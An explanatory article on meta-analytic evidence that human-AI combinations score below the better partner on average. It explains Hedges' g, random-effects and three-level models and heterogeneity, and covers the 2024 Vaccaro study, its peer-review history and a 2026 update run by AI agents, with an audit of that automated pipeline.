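# Meta-analytic evidence that human-AI combinations underperform the better partner

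## What is being compared and how results are pooled

A human-AI combination is a person and an AI system producing one result together, such as a radiologist reading a scan with a model's suggested diagnosis on the screen, or a writer reworking a chatbot's draft. Since 2020, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well such combinations perform, with conflicting results. Some combinations do better than either partner alone, while others do worse than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many separate studies. They found that, on average, combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern for generative AI, the kind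 that produces text, images or code.

### Three scores from one experiment

In a typical experiment, people judge a series of cases whose answers the researchers know, such as hotel reviews that may be fake or photographs of birds to identify. Participants' average score when they work alone is H, and the AI system's score on its own is AI. In the remaining condition, participants see each case together with the AI's answer and then give their own, and the average score of those final answers is HAI. Some experiments recruit different people for the solo and assisted conditions, while others use the same people for both. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 data, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement for house prices in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*. A model estimated the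 price from a table of data about the property, and participants, who also had a photograph that the model lacked, settled on a final figure.

The supplement to the preprint of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) describes how the scores are calculated. Each participant's score is the mean over the cases that participant handled, and the score for the condition is the mean over participants. The condition's standard deviation therefore measures how much participants differ from one another, not how much the cases differ in difficulty.

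Suppose that people alone get 70% of cases right, the AI alone gets 80%, and the combination gets 77%. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 10 percentage points throughout, which is a simplification because an AI model that answers the same cases for every participant has no person-to-person spread. These three scores allow four comparisons, which differ only in the baseline.

| Comparison | HAI against | Gap in the example | In standard deviations |
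|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI synergy | the larger of H and AI | 77 − 80 = −3 points | −0.3 |
| Human augmentation | H | 77 − 70 = +7 points | +0.7 |
| AI augmentation | AI | 77 − 80 = −3 points | −0.3 |
| Comparison with the worse partner | the smaller of H and AI | 77 − 70 = +7 points | +0.7 |

The "better partner" in the first row is the one with the higher average in that experiment. That partner is the baseline for every case in the experiment, even those where the other partner was right.

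The same score of 77% is thus a sizeable gain over the person alone and a loss relative to the AI, because the combination scores between its two partners. If the person had been the better partner, human augmentation and synergy would have been the same comparison. Within one experiment, then, positive augmentation and negative synergy can occur together only if the AI is more accurate than the person. In the preprint's supplement, "negative synergy" means that the combination performs worse than both partners. Ordinarily, including in the 2026 update, the phrase means that the combination performs worse than the better partner.

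The reason to expect a combination to outperform both the person and the AI is that they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the person alone would get 12 of the other 20 right. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would get 92 right. A real participant sometimes overrides the AI rightly and sometimes wrongly. Correcting three of the AI's errors but replacing six of its correct answers with wrong ones gives 80 + 3 − 6, or 77. When the AI is the better partner and the person has the final say on its finished answer, synergy requires the person to correct more errors than they introduce.

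Synergy is the most demanding of the four tests. If the AI alone scores 80% and the combination scores 77%, the AI would get more answers right without the person. If the person alone scored 80%, it would make sense to leave out the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems implicitly expect the combination to beat both partners, since otherwise they would use the better one. A combination that fails this test needs another justification, and often has one. Law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, or a person may catch rare but very serious errors that barely affect average accuracy. Where full automation is ruled out, human augmentation is the right measure, because the realistic alternative to the combination is a person working alone.

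Many studies report only augmentation. Hemmer and colleagues point to a run of experiments in which combinations outperformed individuals, but which often did not examine whether they also outperformed the AI. In the 2026 data, only 171 of 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone, so synergy cannot be computed for the rest.

### Putting different measures on one scale

One experiment reports percentage accuracy, another minutes per task, a third the quality of a summary on a seven-point scale. To average them, both meta-analyses convert each gap into Hedges' g, a difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For two separate groups the formula is

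g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

where M₁ is the combination's average, M₂ is the baseline's average, and S is the pooled standard deviation:

S = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants in the two conditions, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The factor J is the small-sample correction, and a close approximation to it is

J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]

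Without J, the formula gives Cohen's d, which slightly overstates the size of the effect in small samples. The correction is usually small. With ten people in each condition, J is about 0.96 and reduces the example's augmentation from 0.70 to 0.67; with fifty in each, J is above 0.99. The round figures of +0.7 and −0.3 do not include this correction.

A positive g always means the combination did better than the baseline, because the researchers flip the sign for measures on which less is better, such as errors or completion time. By convention, a g around 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of +0.7 means the average assisted participant outscores about 76% of unassisted participants.

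The unit of g is the spread between participants, so g does not directly measure practical importance. The same seven-point gain would give a g of 1.4 in a group with a standard deviation of 5 points. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that a common scale does not make a gain in speed worth the same as a gain in accuracy or creative quality.

### Averaging across experiments

A single experiment leaves much uncertainty about the true effect. With about fifty scores on each side, the example's synergy of −0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.1. The true effect could be a substantial loss or nothing. Pooling many experiments reduces this uncertainty.

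The pooled estimate is a weighted average. In the standard method, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise studies count for more. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviewers of health research. Suppose a second experiment, with about 200 scores on each side, finds a synergy of +0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. The weights are then 25 for the small experiment and 100 for the large one, and the average is +0.18.

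That calculation assumes that both experiments estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of the same wall. The assumption is a poor fit for experiments that use different tasks, AI systems and kinds of participants. A random-effects model instead treats the true effect as varying from one experiment to the next, usually along a bell curve, and estimates the centre of that curve.

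The weights change as a result. In the version that Cochrane (2022) teaches, each study's weight is 1 divided by the sum of two variances: the study's squared standard error and the variance of the true effects between studies, called tau-squared (τ²). If tau-squared is 0.16, the weights in the example become 5 and about 5.9, and the average drops from +0.18 to +0.02. (Two experiments are far too few to estimate tau-squared, so this value is assumed.) The large experiment loses most of its advantage because, although it measures its own true effect very precisely, that effect is only one from a wide range, and the small experiment provides another.

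Experiments often yield more than one effect size. For example, an experiment might test three versions of an AI assistant, the first giving a bare answer, the second adding a confidence level and the third an explanation, and record both accuracy and speed. It would contribute six effect sizes for human augmentation, all measured against the same group of unassisted people. If that group happened to be unusually weak, all six would overstate the benefit of AI assistance. An analysis that treats them as independent findings counts the same chance error six times, and Assink and Wibbelink (2016), in *Fitting three-level meta-analytic models in R*, explain that this leads to overconfidence in the pooled result. Keeping one effect per study, or averaging the six, avoids the problem but discards real differences between the versions.

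A three-level model keeps every effect size and splits the variation among them into three parts. The first is sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who took part. The second is variation in true effects within an experiment, such as between an assistant that explains itself and one that does not. The third is variation in true effects between experiments. The 2024 meta-analysis needed this model because its 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes, and the 2026 update uses it too. Both also cluster their standard errors by experiment to account for shared control groups.

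### Reading the output

The main result of a meta-analysis is the pooled estimate with its confidence interval. The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, so with enough experiments it can become very narrow even when their results differ widely. Heterogeneity is the variation in true effects between experiments, beyond what sampling error would produce.

Tau-squared measures how much the true effects vary between studies. Its square root, tau, is easier to use because it is a standard deviation on the same scale as g. Suppose a meta-analysis reports an average synergy of −0.2, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to −0.1 and a tau of 0.4. The average is clearly negative. But if the true effects are normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 tau of the average, from roughly −1.0 to +0.6, and about 31% are above zero. This range is more useful than the confidence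 interval for deciding whether to combine a person and an AI system on a particular task. A prediction interval refines the range by also accounting for uncertainty in the average.

I-squared (I²), the figure that papers quote most often, is the percentage of the variation in observed effects that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. In symbols, it is τ² / (τ² + the typical sampling variance). Brini and Leung stress that it is a proportion and does not measure how large the differences are. In the 2024 data, I-squared was similar for human augmentation (93.8%) and synergy (97.7%), but tau-squared was 0.40 for augmentation and 1.19 for synergy, so the true effects for synergy had about three times the variance. These figures imply a typical sampling variance of only about 0.03 in both analyses. Because both values of tau-squared are many times larger than that, I-squared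 is above 90% in each case and barely reflects the difference between them. In the three-level model, 73.8 points of the 97.7% for synergy come from differences between experiments and 23.9 from differences between effect sizes within the same experiment.

Heterogeneity this large raises the question of what separates the experiments with gains from those with losses. A moderator is a study feature associated with larger or smaller effects. One example is the type of task. A decision task requires choosing among set options or giving a number, while a creation task requires producing open-ended content such as a text or an image. Meta-regression, which tests for moderators, works like an ordinary regression in which each data point is an effect size and the explanatory variable is the study feature. The 2026 update runs a separate regression for each moderator. The model estimates a pooled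 effect for each category, such as decision tasks or creation tasks, and a further test checks whether the effects differ between categories.

That further test is the right way to judge whether the category matters. Deeks and colleagues call it a mistake to draw that conclusion from an effect that is statistically significant in one category and not in another, since the second category may contain too few studies to show an effect.

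Even a clear difference between categories is weaker evidence than the experiments behind it. Researchers can randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, but they don't randomly assign tasks to experiments. The comparison between experiments is therefore observational, and the effects of correlated features are hard to separate. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants from siblings, where success may appear to depend on the donor's age when it actually depends on the patient's, because siblings tend to be similar in age. Similarly, if the experiments with creation tasks also happened to use weaker AI systems, the AI's weakness could explain the entire gap in synergy between creation and decision tasks, and a regression on task type alone could not distinguish this from an effect of the task.

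## The 2024 finding that combinations score below the better partner

### Early experiments and a first count

By 2020 several experiments had shown people with AI assistance doing worse than the AI would have done alone. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) described "mounting evidence" of this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. These results went against a common expectation that people and AI systems would do best together because their strengths differ. In one of the researchers' own experiments, participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. Some worked unaided, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI designed to be right 75% of the time.

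In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) report that people scored 46% on the nutrition task alone and 74% with the AI, still one percentage point below the AI alone. They listed it with seven other studies of AI systems that explain their answers, and in all eight the AI alone did better than the people using it. The gap was often wider in the other studies. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, people with the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. In another study, people's estimates of house prices were off by an average of $331,000 without help and $232,000 with help from a model, whose own estimates were off by $200,000.

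Bansal and colleagues suspected that the shortfall in earlier studies was partly due to the choice of AI systems, since an AI that is far more accurate than its users leaves them few errors to catch. They ran experiments with 1,626 participants and an AI about as accurate as the average person, and the combination outperformed both partners on every task. The eight earlier studies were chosen for their relevance to AI explanations, so they could not show how common the shortfall was.

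The first systematic count by the group behind the 2024 study came in June 2022, when Andres Campero, Thomas Malone and colleagues posted *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022). They used a ratio of means instead of Hedges' g:

ratio = HAI / max(H, AI)

A ratio of 1.10 means that the combination scored 10% above the better partner. The highest ratio among 79 results was 1.36, from a question-answering task on which people alone got 57% right, the AI alone 50% and the combination 78%.

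The group later submitted the work to *Nature Human Behaviour* as *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*. According to the supplement, the 79 results came from 25 papers, all published in 2021. The mean ratio was 0.96 and the median 0.99, and only 38% of the results were above 1. Keeping only the best result from each paper raised the mean to 0.98, so the low average was not due to a few papers with many poor results.

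The researchers also asked the papers' authors, and those of two other papers, what they expected such a review to find. The median guess among the 49 who replied was that half of the experiments would show a combination beating both partners, with an average ratio of 1.2 and a maximum of 2.0. The typical respondent therefore expected a clear gain on average, but the review found a slight loss.

At this stage the group chose not to calculate a weighted average. In the supplement, they compare doing so to estimating the average weight of all the animals on earth, from micro-organisms to large mammals. Each mix of task, participants and technology could have its own true ratio, and it was unclear how much each should count. Most of the papers also reported too little data to calculate the usual weights.

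The manuscript also reports a test of whether GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, would produce better results. One hundred programmers wrote code for web pages, and GPT-3 improved their speed by 27%. Fifty people who could not program did about as well with GPT-3 as the programmers, and at lower cost. Neither the nonprogrammers nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone.

### What changed in peer review

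Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* contains the letters that editors, reviewers and authors exchanged over the next two years. In May 2023 the editors rejected the manuscript in its existing form but invited a revision. They asked for studies from after 2021 and for a repeat of the GPT-3 experiments on other tasks. They also asked for a response to a reviewer who argued that people supervise AI systems mainly to prevent rare but serious errors.

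Another reviewer, who liked the first half of the paper far more than the second, advised the authors to play down the ratio, cut the programming study and examine which features of experiments are associated with gains. The authors largely followed that advice. They dropped the GPT-3 experiments instead of repeating them, replaced the ratio with Hedges' g, added a moderator analysis and widened the review from 25 papers to 74.

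The revised paper therefore reports a weighted average, which the group had earlier declined to compute. A random-effects model partly answers the original objection because it allows the true effect to differ between experiments. It does not determine which experiments belong in the average or how much each should count. The pooled estimate reflects the mix of tasks that researchers chose to study, just as an average weight for animals would reflect which animals were weighed.

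In the next round, in August 2024, the same reviewer strongly recommended publication but objected to the terms "strong synergy", for a combination that beat both partners, and "weak synergy", for a combination that beat only one of them. The reviewer pointed out that people also do better with Google, Word or Photoshop than without them, and nobody calls that synergy, a word that implies a benefit to both sides. The authors renamed the two outcomes "human-AI synergy" and "human augmentation".

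The new terms also fit the calculations better. The written definition of weak synergy excluded combinations that beat both partners, but the estimate labelled "weak synergy" compared every combination with the person alone, including those that beat both. "Human augmentation" describes that comparison correctly. The preprint still uses the old terms in its main text, so readers may see either pair.

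### How the studies were chosen

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their rules for selecting studies, filing them publicly in advance, which limited their freedom to adjust the rules to suit a result. The wider review was still not a fresh test of the idea, because the group had already seen a shortfall in papers from 2021, a year that the new search also covered.

In July 2023, the researchers searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used the ACM Digital Library and the AIS eLibrary, which specialize in computing and information systems, and the Web of Science, which covers many fields. An abstract had to contain at least one term from each of four groups: words for people, for AI, for collaboration (such as "assist" or "aid") and for experiments (such as "user study"). The search yielded 5,126 papers. After removing duplicates, the researchers screened the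 abstracts and read the promising papers closely. They also checked the references of each paper that qualified and later papers that cited it.

To qualify, a paper had to present an original experiment in which people and an AI system worked together on a task. It had to report numerical scores for the people alone, the AI alone and the combination. It also had to describe the experimental design, state how many people took part in each condition, and give the standard deviations or enough information to calculate them. The researchers accepted only peer-reviewed work in English and excluded simulations.

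Because all three scores must come from one experiment, they also share the same task and measure, so the review does not compare people in one laboratory with a model in another. However, this requirement excludes tasks that one partner cannot do alone. It would have excluded the group's own experiment with non-programmers, which the 2022 preprint had described as a very strong form of synergy.

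Many papers left out a number the researchers needed. Where a paper gave confidence intervals or standard errors, the researchers converted these to standard deviations, and where the raw data were public, they calculated the missing numbers themselves. If a result appeared only in a graph, they wrote to the authors, and if no reply came, they used software to read the values off the graph. They excluded experiments for which none of this worked. 74 papers qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

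### The two averages

The pooled estimate for human-AI synergy was g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small loss by the usual convention. The estimate for human augmentation was g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the average combination would score 2.3 points below the better partner and 6.4 points above the person alone.

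The supplement to the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues gives the two remaining comparisons. Combinations scored well above the worse partner (g = 1.14, interval 0.90 to 1.38). They also scored above the AI alone (g = 0.30, interval −0.03 to 0.62), but that interval includes zero, so this gain could be due to chance. The typical combination scores between its two partners, though the finding is sometimes misread as saying that people and AI do worse together than either does alone.

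Combinations can score above the person on average, and perhaps above the AI too, yet below the better of the two, because the better partner is the AI in some experiments and the person in others. When skilled people work with a poor AI system, their combined score may beat the AI's by a wide margin, which raises the combinations' average advantage over the AI. That margin does not count towards synergy, which in this case depends on whether the people did better than they would have unaided.

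Vaccaro and colleagues read the result as a real shortfall, meaning that using one partner alone would have been better on average for the outcomes the researchers measured. The gain over people working alone supports this reading, because augmentation would have been close to zero if the AI's advice had been worthless or participants had generally ignored it. Participants evidently benefited from the AI, but not enough to match the better partner. The earlier count, which used a different measure and no weights, also pointed to a loss, although the two samples partly overlap.

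The estimated average effect of −0.23 is a poor guide to any one combination, and it does not mean that synergy is rare. If true effects follow a bell curve with the reported tau-squared of 1.19, about 42% of them would be above zero. Similarly, among the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 were positive and 175 were negative.

### Do a few results drive the average?

Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The last row gives the lowest and highest estimates from many repeated analyses.

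| Analysis | Human-AI synergy (g) | Human augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Effect sizes grouped by paper | −0.22 (−0.41 to −0.04) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Outliers and influential results removed | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.69) |
| Estimated values dropped | −0.21 (−0.36 to −0.05) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.75) |
| One effect size, experiment or paper left out at a time | −0.28 to −0.19 | 0.61 to 0.66 |

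The main model treats experiments from the same paper as independent. They have different participants, but they may share a research team, an interface or a style of task. Grouping the experiments by paper to account for this widened the interval slightly and hardly changed the estimate.

To find outliers, the researchers looked for effect sizes more than three standard deviations from the model's prediction. They also calculated Cook's distance, which measures how much the model's results shift when one data point is removed. They flagged 11 effect sizes for synergy and 9 for augmentation. The loss was slightly larger without these, so a few very poor combinations did not cause it. In every leave-one-out analysis, the estimate for synergy stayed negative and statistically significant (p ≤ 0.019).

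Some results relied on numbers read off graphs, which introduces error, and others relied on approximate information from authors. Dropping all of these results changed the synergy estimate by only 0.02.

These checks make it unlikely that the negative sign comes from one paper or one modelling choice. The size of the loss is less certain, since several of the intervals extend nearly to zero and an average loss of 0.05 would hardly matter in practice. All the checks use the same 74 papers, so they cannot detect bias in which experiments researchers ran or published. Separate tests found signs of publication bias for augmentation but not for synergy.

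### Which study features mattered

The researchers then ran a separate regression for each feature to look for moderators. "Yes" in the table means the effect differed significantly between categories at the 5% level. The last column shows whether the feature was in the preregistered plan, as listed in the supplement by Vaccaro and colleagues.

| Feature of the study | Synergy | Augmentation | Preregistered |
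|---|---|---|---|
| Which partner is better alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of data (such as images or text) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of task (decision or creation) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Form of the answer (such as yes/no or a number) | Yes | No | No |
| Type of AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Year of publication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same or different people in each condition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of the AI's answer | No | No | Yes |
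| Display of the AI's confidence | No | No | No |
| Type of participant | No | No | Yes |
| Division of labor | No | No | Yes |

The evidence behind these entries varies in strength. With more than twenty tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no feature mattered. The results for year, type of AI and experimental design had p-values between 0.015 and 0.029, so any one of them could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the result for which partner is better alone (p < 0.001), but that feature was not in the plan made in advance. A "no" can also reflect too little data, as with division of labor, where only four of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments that used it, far too few to rule out a benefit.

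### Relying on the AI too much or too little

To explain the average loss, Vaccaro and colleagues point to two habits described in earlier studies, either of which can prevent synergy. People often rely too much on an AI system, treating its suggestion as a strong guideline and not seeking or weighing further information. At other times they rely on it too little because they dislike or distrust automation.

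The effects of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on which partner is better. Suppose the AI is better and the person makes the final decision. A person who accepts every suggestion will score exactly what the AI scores, so blind acceptance rules out synergy but cannot push the combination below the AI. The combination scores lower than the AI only if harmful overrides outnumber helpful ones. When the person is the better partner, accepting too many of the AI's wrong answers can pull the combination below what the person would score alone, whereas ignoring the AI only misses a possible gain.

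In some experiments, participants appear to have followed nearly all of the AI's recommendations or almost none of them. In the nutrition task, people scored 46% alone and 74% with help from the AI, which scored 75% by itself. They would have scored about this well by following nearly every recommendation. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* includes in its count four results on choosing a drug, where people alone were right 36% of the time and the AI 67%, but the combinations were right only 34% to 37% of the time. Participants who almost completely ignored the AI would have had similar scores.

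Average scores, however, cannot show why combinations scored below the better partner. A combination could score 74% because participants accepted nearly all of the AI's answers, or because they corrected many of its errors but replaced an equal number of its correct answers with wrong ones. The meta-analysis recorded only the average for each condition, not whether participants accepted or rejected the AI's answer on each case, so explanations of the shortfall rest on other research.

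Vaccaro and colleagues also say that synergy may require different forms of interaction from those that help people improve on their own performance, and that recent experiments may not have been designed to produce it. They therefore reject the conclusion that combining people and AI is "a bad idea". In *When humans and AI work best together*, an article from the three authors' business school, MIT Sloan, Malone called the loss "our most surprising finding" but said that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson.

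The authors recommend searching for better ways for humans and AI to work together. They argue that each partner has to be better at some part of the task, and that the process has to give each part to whichever partner does it better. They propose that researchers agree on a set of benchmark tasks, minimum quality standards and how to pay participants, so that progress is easier to track. They also call for an open repository where researchers would deposit their raw data, the AI's outputs and the logs of how participants used them.

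## Whether the finding holds for generative AI

The experiments behind the 2024 averages were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and few of them tested generative AI. Many used a shallow model, such as a regression or a decision tree, which turns a table of data into a prediction. Others used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, or a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which researchers script answers that participants believe come from an AI. A chatbot can write a draft, answer follow-up questions and justify its answers, so people might work with it quite differently from how they work with a model that predicts a house price.

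### An upward trend in the older data

The 2024 results also improved from year to year. The supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint gives these pooled estimates, with 95% confidence intervals for synergy in brackets.

| Experiments | Human-AI synergy (g) | Human augmentation (g) | AI augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2020 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published in 2021 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | 0.60 | −0.11 |
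| Published in 2022 | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Published in 2023 (to June) | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Shallow model | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) | 0.58 | −0.32 |
| Deep learning | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Wizard of Oz | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Because today's generative models are deep learning models, someone reading the table in 2024 could reasonably have expected the next few years of experiments to show no loss, or even a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues were more careful, calling the trend suggestive and saying it might reflect growing attention to designs that elicit synergy. They added that any progress was slow compared with the development of language models. The intervals for 2022 and 2023 also extend well above and below zero.

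The last two columns suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that the AI lost its lead over people. Combinations beat people working alone by about the same margin in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and by somewhat more in 2023. Their results against the AI alone changed much more. In 2020 the average combination was 0.64 above the people and 0.21 below the AI, which puts the AI about 0.85 ahead of the people. The same calculation for 2022 puts the people about 0.24 ahead of the AI. These figures are rough because each average comes from a separate statistical model. By this calculation, shallow models were about 0.9 ahead of their users, and deep learning models were level with theirs.

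The AI systems in the later experiments were weaker relative to the participants than those in the earlier ones. In the same data, combinations tended to beat both partners when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The change in relative accuracy could therefore have produced much of the trend, even if nobody had become better at working with AI.

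### How AutoAnalysis works

To test whether the finding holds for generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues built AutoAnalysis, a system in which AI agents do most of the work of a review team. Each agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. The researchers preregistered the eligibility rules, search strategy, coding scheme and main analyses before running the system.

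The eligibility rules changed in two important ways. The AI now had to be generative, which excluded simple predictive models, rule-based aids and Wizard of Oz set-ups. Papers also no longer had to report how the AI performed alone, so experiments that tested only whether AI helps people could qualify. Most of the other rules stayed the same.

The researchers built their starting set in June 2026 by searching the ACM Digital Library and the Web of Science. They used much the same four groups of search terms as before, but replaced the general words for AI with terms such as "large language model" and "Midjourney". They also added the studies covered by twelve recent reviews of related subjects, including education, programming, creativity and medicine. After removing duplicates, they had 1,759 records.

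An agent then takes each paper that has passed full-text review and queries OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, for the works it cites and the works that cite it. Any of these that qualify become starting points for the next round of the search. By October 26, 2026, this process had produced 15,495 records.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checks each record's bibliographic details and whether the paper is peer-reviewed, then checks the title and abstract against the eligibility rules. It passed 2,403 papers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, looks for a readable copy of each one, reads it, and decides whether it qualifies, giving a reason. It accepted 420.

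The same model then extracts the data, creating a separate record for each combination of experiment, version of the AI assistance and outcome measure. Each record contains the means, standard deviations and numbers of participants, and shows whether a higher score is better. The model also codes features such as the type of task. The extraction yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments, which go into the same kind of three-level model as in 2024.

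The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the figures on the project's website change as new papers appear. The figures below are from the October 26, 2026 release.

### The shortfall reappears

The 2026 pooled estimate for human augmentation was g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), slightly below the 0.64 found in 2024. The estimate for human-AI synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), based on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average combination would score 5.3 points above people alone. It would score 3.5 points below the better partner in the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Every experiment in 2024 contributed to both averages, but most in 2026 contributed only to augmentation, so the two 2026 averages come from different sets of experiments.

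The new analysis replicates the earlier result in a set of studies that hardly overlaps with the first, although the same three researchers designed both analyses. It does not show that generative AI has made the shortfall worse. The two synergy estimates differ by 0.12, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.12, so chance could easily account for it.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged 8 of the 54 experiments as outliers because their results differed significantly from the predictions of a model fitted to the others. Without these 8, the estimate shrinks to −0.20 (p = 0.004), so a few very poor results account for over two-fifths of the new estimate. In the 2024 analysis, removing outliers had made the loss slightly larger. Removing outliers does not necessarily correct the estimate, since an experiment can be an outlier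 simply because the combination did very badly. For augmentation, removing 49 outlying experiments lowers the estimate from 0.53 to 0.45.

The effects again varied widely, with an I-squared above 90% for both synergy and augmentation. Experiments that divided the labor between the person and the AI did better on both, while explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation only. Tests for publication bias again raised concerns about the augmentation result but not the synergy result.

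### How far to trust the automated review

Vaccaro and colleagues audited the pipeline themselves and with another AI agent. They reviewed 30 papers at each stage (screening, full-text review and extraction). They call this a sanity check because the samples were small and the checkers were not independent. The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, also drew 30 random papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions, and the disagreements were borderline cases. It agreed with 83% of the full-text decisions and could not access the full text for the rest. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

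Samples of 30 papers give imprecise estimates. Agreement on 27 of 30 papers is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%, and agreement on 25 of 30 with a rate from about 66% to 93%. Some agreement would also occur by chance. Only about 16% of records passed screening, and two agents that passed papers at random at that rate would agree 74% of the time. Finding no extraction errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but a sample of that size would fairly often contain no errors even if one paper in twenty had them.

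The extraction audit is even more limited for synergy, because only about one experiment in eight reported a score for the AI alone. If the audited papers were typical, only about four of them were relevant to the synergy estimate.

Two language models can also agree and both be wrong, because they can misread a confusing experiment in the same way even if different companies trained them. Vaccaro and colleagues say that larger, independent audits are needed. These audits would have to look for eligible papers that the pipeline missed as well as mistakes in the papers it kept.

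*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stricter test of a different automated pipeline, otto-SR. At screening, otto-SR kept 96.7% of eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for the traditional method of two human reviewers. It extracted 93.1% of data correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. Its developers used it to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, and it found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. These figures don't transfer to AutoAnalysis, which uses other models on a more varied literature. But they make it hard to dismiss a review just because agents carried it out, and they suggest that the hand-built dataset of 2024 may also contain errors.

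If an agent mistook a standard error for a standard deviation in groups of 25 people, it would inflate g fivefold. That would tend to produce an outlier, and the loss remains when outliers are removed. Recording the wrong condition as "AI alone", such as a model with a worse prompt than the one participants used, could matter more because it could shift the synergy estimate without producing extreme values.

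### Why the improvement did not continue

The estimate was 0.11 for the first half of 2023 and is −0.35 for generative AI. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large between two such estimates, but 2023 was the best of four years, so comparing against it exaggerates the fall. The generative AI estimate is not clearly lower than the overall 2024 average.

The relative strength of the partners offers a more specific explanation. In the 2026 data, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. If the AI systems of 2022 and early 2023 were unusually weak compared with their users, and generative models then regained the lead on decision tasks, synergy would have risen and then fallen even if people's skill at using AI hadn't changed. This explanation fits the figures from both reviews, but neither review tests it directly. The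 reviews also used different eligibility rules, so combining their results into one time series is risky.

Vaccaro and colleagues had suggested that the earlier rise might come from researchers designing experiments with synergy in mind. Most of the newer experiments do not seem to have been designed that way, since they include no score for the AI alone. The authors conclude from the repeated shortfall that synergy remains a challenge "even with the broader capabilities of generative AI", and that better ways of working together have to accompany better models.

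### Creativity

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is one of the twelve reviews that supplied AutoAnalysis with its first papers. It is a meta-analysis of 28 studies of creative work, with 8,214 participants. Tasks included writing a short story, proposing a new product and listing unusual uses for a brick, and the scores came from expert or lay judges or from automatic measures of originality. Most of the studies compared people with language models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

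People with AI assistance produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27). The AI alone did about as well as people alone (g = −0.05). The meta-analysis did not compare assisted people with the AI alone, so it does not estimate synergy.

These averages don't establish that combinations beat the better partner, even though assisted people score 0.27 above unassisted people, who are level with the AI. The two averages come from partly different studies. And even when people and AI are level on average, one of them is usually ahead in any given experiment, so the better partner's scores average higher than those of either people or AI. The result only hints that creative work may be more favourable to combinations, in line with the small positive 2024 estimate for creation tasks.

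Holzner and colleagues also found that people who used AI produced much less diverse ideas than people who did not (g = −0.86). Scoring each person's work separately does not measure this loss. For example, each story may be a little better while the stories as a group become more alike. This hardly matters to a company that wants one good slogan, but it could outweigh the gain in quality for one that wants fifty different product ideas.

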